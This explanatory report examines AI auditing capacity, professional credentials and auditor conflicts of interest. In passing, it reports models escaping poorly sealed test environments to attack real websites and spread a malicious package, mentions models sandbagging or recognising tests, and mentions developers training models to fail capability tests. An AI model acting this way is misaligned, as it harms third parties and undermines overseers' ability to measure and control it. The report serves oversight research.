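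Even the people already in the field often lack the time and computing power to do the work well. Brundage and colleagues found that test periods rarely exceeded a few weeks and often lasted only days, while certification in aviation takes months. Companies allow very few queries and sometimes update a model halfway through an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. METR takes no money from AI companies but relies on them for large amounts of free model use.

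Short test periods make the staff shortage worse. If an evaluation takes 48 weeks of one person's time, an auditor with eight weeks to finish it needs six people. With two weeks, it needs 24, which is nearly all of METR's technical staff.

### Does an audit team have to mirror the developer's?

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, thinks audit teams need to be much broader than they are. He told Krywko that an audit team should match the development team's expertise role for role, because it can't audit the work of a role it lacks. If a developer has specialists in collecting training data, reinforcement learning, security and product design, the auditor would need specialists in all four.

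The METR pilot at Anthropic gives his view some support, because a general auditor with a checklist would probably have missed the flaw in the monitoring system. But a single person found it, so the pilot shows the value of specialist knowledge but is little evidence of how large an audit team needs to be.

Other industries do not follow Chiodo's rule strictly. Bank auditors test a sample of transactions, check whether the bank's own controls work, and call in specialists for tasks such as valuing complex securities, but they do not bring a counterpart for every trader and programmer. One experienced engineer can also cover several related roles in an AI company. The development team may lack some skills an auditor needs, such as detecting altered records, so an audit team that matched every development role could still have gaps.

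Chiodo's argument works better as a limit on what auditors may conclude. An auditor with no expertise in biological weapons should not report that a developer's biological safeguards are adequate. It can subcontract that part or state that the audit did not cover it. Under this limit, a whole-company audit would still need a far larger team than the one to three people who carried out the METR pilot and the OpenAI investigation.

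### A worked estimate

The staff-weeks that audits require each year are the product of the number of developers, the audits each developer needs per year, the size of the audit team, and the weeks each audit takes. None of these figures is settled, so the calculation below is mainly useful for showing which ones matter.

To estimate the supply, suppose that "a few hundred" means 300 people, and that 100 of them work for the UK AI Security Institute and are not available for hire. If the other 200 each work 44 weeks a year and spend a quarter of that time on audits, they supply 2,200 staff-weeks a year. The quarter is a guess that leaves time for research, running their organisations and existing commitments. Apollo Research, for example, has advertised for engineers to evaluate the major laboratories' models every couple of weeks.

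The baseline demand estimate assumes one audit a year, the frequency Illinois will require, for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord. It uses a team of six, which is reasonable because Irwin reports that six METR staff were to receive employee-style access under an arrangement announced in October. Each audit lasts eight weeks, within the "weeks to a few months" of an AAL-1 audit. The other rows change these assumptions. A team of 12 working for 26 weeks represents AAL-2, and a team of 30 approximates Chiodo's mirror.

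| Type of audit | Developers | Audits a year | Team | Weeks | Staff-weeks needed | Share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, yearly | 6 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 288 | 13% |
| Light, four times a year | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1,152 | 52% |
| Deeper, yearly | 6 | 1 | 12 | 26 | 1,872 | 85% |
| Deeper, yearly, more developers | 12 | 1 | 12 | 26 | 3,744 | 170% |
| Mirrored team, half the year | 6 | 1 | 30 | 26 | 4,680 | 213% |
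| Mirrored team, all year | 6 | 1 | 30 | 44 | 7,920 | 360% |

The length of the audit affects demand most. Starting from the light yearly audit, extending the work from eight weeks to 44 multiplies demand by 5.5. Enlarging the team from six people to 30 multiplies it by five, going from one audit a year to four multiplies it by four, and doubling the number of developers only doubles it. The depth of the audits therefore matters more than the number of companies a law covers. The share of time that staff spend on audits affects supply about as much as team size affects demand. Supply falls to 880 staff-weeks at 10 percent and rises to 4,400 at 50 percent.

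These results agree with Brundage and colleagues, who think broad coverage at the lower assurance levels is probably achievable but that auditors could not immediately meet universal demand for the highest. The cost of the light audit is also plausible. If each auditor costs $400,000 a year including overheads, 48 staff-weeks come to about $436,000, which is within their estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1. The deeper audit would cost about $2.8 million, well above their minimum of $1 million for AAL-2, so assuming a team of 12 for half a year may be too generous.

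It may also be too small for what some lawmakers and evaluators want. A Massachusetts bill, which was before a conference committee in November, would require a yearly compliance audit and a separate evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, told Irwin that ongoing auditing was "a really intensive ask," though not an insurmountable one. In September Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who follow development from the inside would need to be present for much of the year, as in the table's last row.

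The totals do not show two further problems. Work does not arrive evenly. The Illinois duty, for example, begins on the same day for every developer already over its threshold. The 200 people also have different specialities, and an expert in deception cannot fill in for a biologist, so one speciality could run out of people while the field as a whole appears to have spare capacity.

### When Europe ran short of medical-device certifiers

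The EU's Medical Device Regulation shows what can happen when a law requires more checks than qualified people can carry out. The regulation, adopted in 2017, set stricter requirements for devices and required the notified bodies that certify them to requalify. It took effect in May 2021, and manufacturers had until May 2024 to replace more than 20,000 old certificates.

By October 2022, according to the European Commission, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 by the deadline. Many manufacturers had added to the backlog by applying late or sending incomplete files. The Commission feared that hospitals would run short of devices, and in March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. To qualify, manufacturers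 had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024.

Frontier AI has far fewer companies to check, so a queue of thousands is unlikely. A shortage of auditors would probably lead to shallower audits instead. Notified bodies have to apply detailed requirements before they can issue a certificate, so work piled up when there were too few of them. The Illinois law has no detailed auditing standard and no minimum number of hours, so understaffed auditors could finish every audit on time by doing less on each one. The public would find that much harder to notice than a backlog.

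Notified bodies that certify medical devices may have to learn to assess AI while they are still working through their backlog of older device files. Under the May 2026 agreement, the AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, five months before the last extended deadline for medical devices.

### Ways to add capacity

Universities are probably the quickest source of new technical staff. Brundage and colleagues note that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors already have many of the necessary skills, and that some would welcome the income and experience. They would need training in how to handle evidence and confidential material. Many will also hope to work for the companies they audit, which is a reason to give them limited technical tasks at first. If 100 academics each gave four weeks a year, they would add 400 staff-weeks, more than the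 light yearly audits of all six developers would take. Few of them could lead an audit, however, because most academics lack the necessary experience.

Consortia would let existing specialists spend less time on administration. A large accounting firm could run the project, examine the company's governance and manage confidential documents, while METR or a biosecurity group did the technical tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that responsibility can become unclear when several organisations share an audit, and they would make one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. The lead auditor would need enough technical knowledge to recognise poor work by a subcontractor.

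Legislators can also phase in the duties. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin that they were working on a federal bill under which the government would do some of the assessments until enough private auditors existed. But the government would have to recruit from the same small pool as private auditors. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the US or EU might need hundreds of audit staff, about as many people as now do this work worldwide. It might be better to start with light audits of every large developer and require deeper ones as capacity grows. Legislators would then need to know how fast capacity is growing. Brundage and colleagues recommend public reports on the state of the field at least every quarter.

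Automation could add more capacity than any of these measures. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. On METR's mostly software-based tasks, the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. A three-week assignment like the METR pilot takes about 120 hours. If the trend continues, models will be able to complete tasks of that length half the time around the middle of 2027.

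These numbers are promising for the parts of an audit that resemble software work, such as repeating a developer's tests, searching logs and looking for flaws in a monitoring system. But a 50% success rate is good enough for an audit only if someone can tell which attempts succeeded. The longest measured tasks have answers that can be checked, whereas an auditor often has to judge whether an explanation is believable or a safeguard is adequate. The investigators at OpenAI already had trouble with unreliable AI agents.

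The saving also depends on how much of the work AI can take over. Suppose reading records and running tests take 60 percent of an audit's staff time, and AI cuts the human effort for that part to a tenth. The audit would still need 46 percent of the original staff time, because people would have to interview employees, settle disputes over access and take responsibility for the conclusion. The deeper yearly audits of 12 developers in the table would then need 78 percent of the supply instead of 170 percent, but a mirrored team working all year would still need 166 percent.

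More capable models also create more work for auditors. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve, so evaluators have to keep building longer and more difficult tests. Automating audits also raises a problem of independence, because the best models for the job come from the companies that need auditing. An auditor who uses a developer's model to examine that developer would have to check that the model does not overlook the developer's faults, perhaps by giving a sample of the same evidence to a competitor's model and to a person.

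## What would make AI auditing a recognised profession?

AI auditing already has international standards, training courses and several private credentials. But it has no agreed test of competence, and an auditor who does poor work can nearly always keep working. Accounting once had the same gaps and took about a century to fill most of them.

### Six features of a profession

Sociologists have long argued over what separates a profession from other skilled work. Ernest Greenwood's *Attributes of a Profession* (1957) listed features such as a body of theory and a code of ethics. Harold Wilensky, in *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964), studied the order in which occupations acquired such features, typically starting with full-time work and training schools and ending with licensing laws and a formal code. Six features from this literature are useful for judging AI auditing:

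- A body of knowledge that practitioners share and most outsiders lack.
- Entry qualifications, such as an exam and supervised experience.
- Practice standards, which guide the work and let others judge whether someone did it properly.
- A code of ethics that includes a duty to the public as well as to the paying client.
- Discipline, meaning that someone can investigate practitioners and remove the bad ones.
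- Legal recognition, which may protect a title or reserve certain work for licence holders.

Magali Larson's *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) gives a more sceptical account of professions, describing them partly as a way to control a market. A licence can keep out both incompetent people and unwelcome competitors.

### How accounting became a profession

Scottish accountants founded the first modern accounting societies, and the Edinburgh society received a royal charter in 1854. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales followed in 1880. Their members gained a title and a reputation, but anyone could still work as an accountant.

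American accountants started with much lower standing. A member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed US companies, describes how they gained recognition in *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*. Businesses took difficult accounting problems to their lawyers or bankers, so New York's accountants formed a society and lobbied for a licence. In 1896 New York passed the first law creating certified public accountants (CPAs). By 1917 a national institute had written rules of conduct and an entry exam that states could adopt.

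Audits became compulsory in the 1930s. After the 1929 stock market crash, senators considered making company directors or government auditors responsible for the accuracy of financial statements. Colonel Arthur Carter, president of the New York society, argued for independent accountants instead. When Senator Alben Barkley asked who would audit the auditors, Carter replied, "our conscience." The Securities Act of 1933 required independent audits of companies offering securities to the public, and a second law in 1934 led to yearly audits of listed companies.

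American accountants still had no general auditing standards in 1938, when it emerged that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of its assets, including stock in warehouses that did not exist. Its auditors had relied on paperwork, which was normal practice. The next year the accountants' institute told its members to observe stocktaking and to confirm debts with customers. It adopted general standards for what every audit should involve in 1948, about 15 years after American companies began buying compulsory audits.

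Discipline took even longer to develop. Accounting firms began reviewing one another in the 1970s, but Congress created an outside regulator, the PCAOB, in 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom exposed the weakness of self-regulation.

### Standards for certifiers and evaluators

The most developed AI standards concern how a company manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, requires a company that builds or uses AI to set policies and objectives, assess risks and put controls in place. An outside certifier can confirm that the company has done so. The certificate covers the management system, so a company could hold one and still sell a model with serious faults.

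In July 2025 ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard for certifiers. The standard requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the company to label its products as certified.

ISO/IEC 42006 contains some of the most specific entry requirements in the field. An auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent professional training, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. They also need 24 hours of training and recent experience of auditing management systems, with a minimum of ten days or three audits. Until the end of 2027, a team leader can count three information security audits in place of three AI management audits. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, but none of these minimums involves testing a model, so someone could meet them all without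 being able to tell whether a model has abilities that don't show up in tests.

Its rules on independence are stricter than those in Illinois. A certifier may not sell a client advice on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and it may not carry out the client's internal audits under another name. If the client withholds so much confidential material that an adequate audit is impossible, the certifier must postpone the audit until the client grants access.

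Two other rules would be awkward for frontier audits. A certifier must have insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover, and a small nonprofit might not be able to afford enough to cover a client the size of Google. Certifiers also cannot outsource certification work, although they can use individual outside experts, so a consortium in which an accounting firm handed the technical tests to METR would probably not qualify.

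A company can lose its certificate and a certifier can lose its accreditation, but individual auditors do not hold a licence under ISO/IEC 42006. If one certifier dismissed an auditor for careless work, another could still hire them. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. In India, NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) requires certifiers to meet ISO/IEC 42006 and define the knowledge that each client's audit calls for, but NABCB does not accredit them separately for sectors such as health or finance.

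AEF-1 is closer to frontier work. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models. Brundage and colleagues summarise it as covering the evaluator's identity, the scope of the assessment, limits on access and constraints on publication. For example, readers should learn if a developer allowed only a week of black-box access and reserved the right to block the results. That would improve on many current reports. But AEF-1 applies to assessments, so it does not give individual evaluators a status they could lose for incompetence.

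Governments are also writing guidance. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises nine countries and the European Union, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, which describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. National institutes have added advice, some of which UK AISI summarises. Canada's institute wants evaluators to explain their methods but withhold details that could help attackers, and France's advises those with limited time to start by asking which results would affect a decision.

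This advice is sensible, but it is not nearly detailed enough for two auditors to follow it and expect to reach the same answer. NIST, the US standards agency, does not plan to prescribe methods in its proposed draft standard on AI testing, because they are changing too fast.

### Credentials for individual auditors

ISACA, an international association for IT auditors, offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). Candidates must already hold an approved audit or accounting qualification. ISACA's *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites* describes the expansion of the approved list beyond certified information systems auditors, certified internal auditors and CPAs. A METR researcher who had spent years testing frontier models would still need one of the approved qualifications to be eligible.

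The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts 150 minutes, according to the training company Digicomp. CFOtech US reports that the exam covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. Such an exam can test whether a candidate knows what prompt injection is (hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads), but not whether the candidate would find that weakness in a real system.

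According to ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?*, holders lose the credential unless they complete 30 hours of AI education every three years, keep their original qualification active and follow a code of ethics. They never have to retake the exam, according to the US occupational database O*NET OnLine. Thirty hours seems very little, because the length of task AI models can complete would double ten times in each three-year renewal period if the trend in METR's time horizons continued. Anyone who lost the credential could still audit AI systems, because no law requires it.

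The nonprofit ForHumanity writes criteria for auditing AI systems, and certifies people to audit against those it wrote for the EU AI Act. *ForHumanity Certified Auditor (FHCA)* lists the skills involved, including assessing a system's risks, classifying it under the Act and deciding what the audit should cover. It also describes conformity with ForHumanity's standards as the highest level of compliance with the Act. That description has no legal force, since only a notified body can issue a certificate where the Act requires one.

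ForHumanity's *IAAIS Audit Manual v1.5* (2023) has a chapter on auditors' accreditation, licensing, ethics and responsibility. ForHumanity can presumably withdraw its own credential, but it cannot stop anyone from auditing.

The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is a membership body that promotes shared standards and good practice. Auditors can work without belonging to it, so expulsion would mainly damage an auditor's reputation.

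In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology proposed a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that AI assurance requires. These would prepare the way for a scheme to certify or register individual professionals. Auditors cannot yet earn or lose professional status under the plan, but it starts with the parts of a profession that depend least on settled technical methods.

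### The accountants' joint offering with AIUC

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has taken a more commercial route. In October, Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA had joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents. The partners call their offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. This would include the risk of a customer-service agent leaking account details. Business risk is much narrower than the catastrophic risks that frontier audits have to consider.

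The offering combines a SOC 2 examination, in which a CPA checks a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy, with a separate certification of the AI agent itself, called AIUC-1. For AIUC-1, an auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts, according to Sensiba, one of the participating audit firms. The audit is yearly, but AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

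Sensiba's accreditation is provisional until the firm completes a witnessed audit to the required standard. Watching a firm do the work is a much better test of competence than a multiple-choice exam. In SOC 2 auditing, a CPA who breaks the profession's rules can also lose their state licence.

The weakness is AIUC's overlapping roles, which Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, describes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC accredits the auditors, writes the framework, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The company seeking certification also chooses its auditor and decides which of its products counts as an agent.

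AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest, because they would lose money if they certified a dangerous agent. That gives AIUC a reason to be strict, but only about losses the policy covers. The incentive would also be weaker if AIUC passed most of the risk to other insurers.

The accounting part of the offering is also about to change. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, reports that the AICPA is taking comments on the proposed criteria until 15 January 2027. The accounting firm KPMG expects the changes to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

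### How AI auditing measures up

| Feature | What AI auditing has, as of December 2026 | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Body of knowledge | Research on testing models; standards for managing AI risk | Agreement on which tests reliably measure dangerous abilities |
| Entry qualifications | ISO/IEC 42006 minimums; the AAIA exam; witnessed audits for AIUC-1 firms | A practical exam in frontier auditing |
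| Practice standards | AEF-1 for disclosure; ISO/IEC 42006 for certifying management systems | Detailed criteria and methods for frontier audits |
| Code of ethics | Separate codes for ISACA members and accountants | One code, with a duty to the public, that also binds specialist evaluators |
| Discipline | ISACA can revoke the AAIA; accreditation bodies can act against certifiers | Anyone with the power to bar a bad auditor from all frontier audits |
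| Legal recognition | Notified bodies in the EU; California's register, compulsory for some audits from 2029 | A protected title or licence for frontier auditors |

The most serious gap is probably professional discipline. An incompetent auditor may learn from experience, but one who gives favourable reports in return for repeat business has no reason to change unless someone can bar them from auditing.

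### A tiered accreditation programme

Brundage and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program that would fill several of these gaps. Auditors would first have to show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then earn endorsements in specialities such as evaluating models' abilities, alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions), information security or biosecurity.

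Organisations could also earn accreditation if they had enough accredited staff and a good system for checking the quality of their own work. Governments might require an accredited organisation when they buy AI services for sensitive uses. People without accreditation could still join an audit in a limited role, such as analysing test results. For example, a doctoral student in biology might help assess a model's answers about viruses, supervised by an auditor with the biosecurity endorsement, while working towards the basic qualification.

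Accredited auditors could lose the credential for serious violations, but that would matter only if someone refused audits by people who had lost it. Illinois, for instance, could treat accreditation as proof of the "demonstrated competence" that its law requires. The White House accord's signatories could promise to hire only accredited auditors.

The proposal does not say who would run the programme at first or what the exams would contain. A practical exam would probably work best. Examiners could give candidates a model with a planted fault, a set of incomplete company records and a week to report what they could and could not conclude. This exam would be expensive to run, and examiners would have to replace the fault regularly. But it would test the most important skill, judging what the evidence supports, and a candidate who reported that the evidence was insufficient could still pass.

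The programme's backers include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who would be among the first candidates, and two people from AIUC, which already accredits auditors for its own certificate. An exam board would need enough outsiders to stop existing evaluators from designing the qualification around themselves.

### Should accountants or machine-learning researchers form the core?

Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions develop by competing for control of particular kinds of work. Accountants and machine-learning researchers are now competing for control of AI auditing.

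The case for accountants as AI auditors rests on their institutions. *A new frontier*, in the AICPA's magazine Journal of Accountancy, points to their licensing system, independence rules and standards set through a formal process. *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), a joint release by CPA Canada and the AICPA, makes a similar case. Both bodies represent people who would gain work from AI audits, the same reason senators were suspicious of Colonel Carter in 1933.

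A more persuasive argument is that accountants have already worked out how to organise an audit of almost anything. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* recommends ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance outside financial auditing, which separates the roles in an audit. In a frontier audit, the developer would be responsible for the model, METR might measure its abilities, a regulator could commission the audit, an audit firm would reach the conclusion, and the public would rely on it. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, thinks the missing part is the content, but this is a large gap because the content includes how to tell whether a model is safe.

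The magazine article concedes that accountants would need IT specialists and that nobody has settled the criteria. It also describes a "scope negotiation," in which the AI vendor first considers its own risks and what it wants to guard against. That may suit a company selling résumé software, but a frontier developer might leave a serious risk out of the scope because it had failed to notice it.

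The case for using machine-learning researchers as auditors starts from how AI differs from financial records. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* names three differences: the same input can produce different outputs, evaluators often cannot see how a model reached its answer, and AI systems can act on their own. An accountant who checks the same invoice twice should get the same result, but a model might refuse a dangerous request 99 times and answer it on the hundredth. The auditor has to know how many times to repeat a test, and whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

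Researchers would also take less time to train than accountants. ISO/IEC 42006 lets an experienced technologist qualify with 24 hours of training and ten days of supervised auditing. No course of that length would teach an accountant to recognise when a model was deliberately underperforming. But researchers may underestimate what accountants learn on the job. The PCAOB board member describes how junior auditors develop judgement and scepticism by doing basic work under supervision, and worries that AI will take over that work. AI auditing could have the same problem from the start if AI agents read all the logs and junior staff read only the summaries.

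Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that an audit needs both assurance and technical expertise, and that neither automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Her firm sells AI audits, but the point is sound. Who leads should depend on what is being audited. An accountant can lead an audit of whether a company follows its own procedures, with technical help. A technical specialist should lead a frontier audit that has to detect deception, and an assurance specialist should have the authority to reject any conclusion the evidence does not support.

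### Would credentials now come too early?

The main argument for waiting is that a credential could preserve bad methods. Exam writers have to decide which answers are correct, and training companies then teach those answers for years. Brundage and colleagues warn that conventional standards take years to update while AI changes within months, and that companies start to optimise for a measure once they are judged by it. If the exam taught auditors to run a particular test for cyberattack skills, developers might train their models to do badly on that test, and accredited auditors would keep reporting that the models lacked those skills.

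The history of accounting partly supports this worry. The auditors of McKesson & Robbins were licensed professionals who followed normal practice, and their qualifications gave investors more confidence than their methods deserved.

Credentials could also exclude people whose independence is valuable. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender and found error rates of up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. They did not need an auditor's licence or the companies' permission. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, also made a case for outsiders, arguing that companies' tests of their own products can be biased. If only credentialed people could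 audit AI, companies could easily dismiss or even silence such critics. Exam fees, insurance and compulsory audit experience would also be harder for a university group or a small charity to manage than for a large accounting firm.

But waiting also carries risks. The White House accord's signatories are about to hire auditors and can choose almost anyone. If auditors have no credential, a board member or an official with no technical background has little way to tell a serious auditor from a confident consultant. If early audits turn out to be worthless, the public may also stop trusting good ones.

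Some parts of a qualification don't depend on settled methods. Auditors can already learn to disclose conflicts of interest, keep a record of evidence, protect confidential material and claim no more than the evidence supports. New York licensed accountants half a century before the profession adopted general auditing standards, so a profession can start with entry rules and ethics. But it would be a mistake to let the public assume that the auditing methods are equally mature.

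Measuring how often auditors agree would help show when a method is ready to be taught and examined. Brundage and colleagues recommend checking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If five qualified teams examined the same model and three called its biological safeguards adequate while two did not, examiners should not yet treat any one team's method as correct. If all five agreed, the case for teaching their method would be stronger, although they could still share the same blind spot.

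A basic credential in ethics and evidence therefore seems worth introducing now, with technical endorsements that expire after about a year unless the holder passes a new practical test. To protect outsiders, a law could require accredited auditors for compulsory audits and leave everyone free to test public products and publish what they find. California's register comes close to this, because it covers only audits of compliance with state law. Academics and charities would still need a way to join audits that require inside access. They could take the limited roles that Brundage and colleagues suggest for people without accreditation, as long as the lead auditor could not remove their disagreements from the report.

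## What happens when a company chooses and pays its own auditor?

Auditors tend to be more lenient towards companies that choose and pay them. Studies of bond ratings, car inspections and factory audits all suggest this, though the effects range from tiny to very large. A company's freedom to choose its auditor seems to contribute more to this leniency than the fee does. For-profit auditors are the most exposed to this problem because they depend on these fees.

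### The firms that sell AI audits

Accounting firms have by far the most staff. EY, one of the four largest, employs about 400,000 people worldwide. Its paper *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link et al., 2026) encourages company directors to oversee AI more actively. EY sells advice on AI strategy as well as audits, and it has long audited the accounts of Alphabet and Meta. If it also audited their AI safety, a dispute over one unfavourable report could put much larger contracts at risk.

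Certification firms check clients against published standards. Schellman, which began with cybersecurity assessments, now sells accredited AI assurance. Its chief executive, Desai, says such work can go wrong if the auditor helped design the controls it is checking, or if it agrees to a scope so narrow that customers mistake a limited finding for approval of the whole system.

Specialist companies test AI models directly. Irregular, an Israeli start-up that raised $80 million from investors in 2025, sets hacking challenges for the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026).

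Irregular became widely known after it ran tests on machines that should have been sealed off from the internet but weren't, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real computer systems. One OpenAI model attacked a website that had the same name as the test's fictional target. An Anthropic model uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Irregular declined to say whether the same flaw had affected other clients. Although nothing suggests that Irregular went easy on anyone, the episode shows how much several of the largest developers depend on one small supplier. The public learned about the break-ins mainly from the developers.

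### Why use for-profit auditors at all?

For-profit firms can grow quickly. A firm that expects more audit fees next year can borrow or raise money from investors and start hiring now, whereas a nonprofit has to persuade donors first. If EY moved 0.1 percent of its staff into AI audits, it would add 400 people to a field of a few hundred, though most of the 400 would have to leave the technical tests to specialists.

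Large firms also have insurance and money, so they could pay damages if someone harmed by a careless audit sued them. They have routines for keeping evidence and for having a second senior person review a conclusion before it goes out. When developers pay for audits, the companies that create the risk bear the cost, and the funding doesn't have to be negotiated in the public budget every year.

The best argument for a large audit firm may be that it has thousands of other clients, so it can lose an AI developer and stay in business. A start-up auditor with three customers may not survive losing one.

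### A simple model of the conflict

Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer's safeguards against biological misuse are weaker than the developer claims. The auditor can report this plainly, or can call it "an area for continued improvement" and give the company a clean report. An auditor who cared only about money would soften the finding if

d × V > q × L

Here d is the added chance of losing the client after an adverse report, V is the value of keeping that client, q is the chance that someone later exposes the false clean report, and L is what the auditor would then lose.

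Suppose, using invented numbers, that a client is worth $10 million in future profit to its auditor and that an adverse report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points. Reporting honestly then costs the auditor $3 million on average. If softening the report carries a 5 percent chance of exposure, and exposure would cost the auditor $40 million, softening costs $2 million on average, which leaves the auditor $1 million better off than reporting honestly. At a 10 percent chance of exposure, softening would cost $4 million on average, and the auditor would be better off reporting honestly.

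An auditor with a few large clients faces a stronger temptation than one with many small clients, even if their total business is the same. The table compares hypothetical firms that each expect $100 million in future profit, spread equally among their clients. It assumes that d is still 30 percentage points, q is still 5 percent, and exposure would destroy the firm.

| Number of equal clients | Value of each client (V) | Expected cost of honesty (d × V) | Expected cost of softening (q × L) | What pays better |
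|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 million | $0.3 million | $5 million | Honesty |
| 20 | $5 million | $1.5 million | $5 million | Honesty |
| 6 | $16.7 million | $5 million | $5 million | Neither |
| 4 | $25 million | $7.5 million | $5 million | Softening |

Six companies signed the White House accord. With these numbers, an auditor whose only clients were those six would exactly break even. If the chance of exposure were only 1 percent, the auditor would need 30 equal clients to break even, which is more than the number of frontier developers.

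Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. An auditor with six equal clients would exceed both limits, since each would supply 16.7 percent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other work so they depend less on each client. Taking on other work seems better, because a higher limit would leave the dependence in place. But other work would pull scarce specialists away from frontier models.

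The model leaves out conscience, which matters to many auditors. It treats softening a report as a calculated choice, when an auditor may just be giving a good client the benefit of the doubt. It also ignores that the people who write a firm's reports may have far more at stake with one client than the firm does, as happened at Arthur Andersen.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. The total was about 0.6 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, far below any limit on client fees. According to the model, a firm with so many other clients should have been strict.

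David Duncan, the Arthur Andersen partner who led Enron's audit, had built his career on Enron. In February 2001, Andersen's senior partners discussed whether to keep the client. They noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. The next month, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an internal expert who had objected to some of its accounting, Andersen took him off Enron's work. That November Enron cut its reported profits for earlier years by nearly $600 million, and in December it went bankrupt.

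The threat of ruin was not enough to make the people in charge of Andersen's Enron account behave cautiously. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing justice, after its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm, which had employed 85,000 people, had all but disappeared.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam tested whether fees distort auditors' judgement in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002). They studied more than 1,000 financially distressed American companies, whose auditors had to decide whether to warn that the company might not survive the year. Auditors who earned more from consulting for a company were no less likely to give the warning. This is good evidence that fees do not always corrupt auditors, at least when the truth is likely to come out within months.

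Andersen's experience is a reason to check how much individual partners at an AI auditor depend on one client. A large accounting firm could get a tiny fraction of its revenue from OpenAI while the partner running its frontier AI practice relied on OpenAI for half of that practice's revenue. A limit on the share of revenue from one client would be more useful if it applied to that partner's practice as well as to the whole firm.

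### What changed when bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and its rival S&P did the same in July 1974. So for about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment models.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging them, its ratings rose to the same level as Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the rise, because Moody's ratings of the same bonds served as the benchmark.

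The average increase was about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up by a whole category. It saved an issuer roughly 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P became more generous only towards bonds with higher expected fees, where it had more to gain, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more need of a higher rating.

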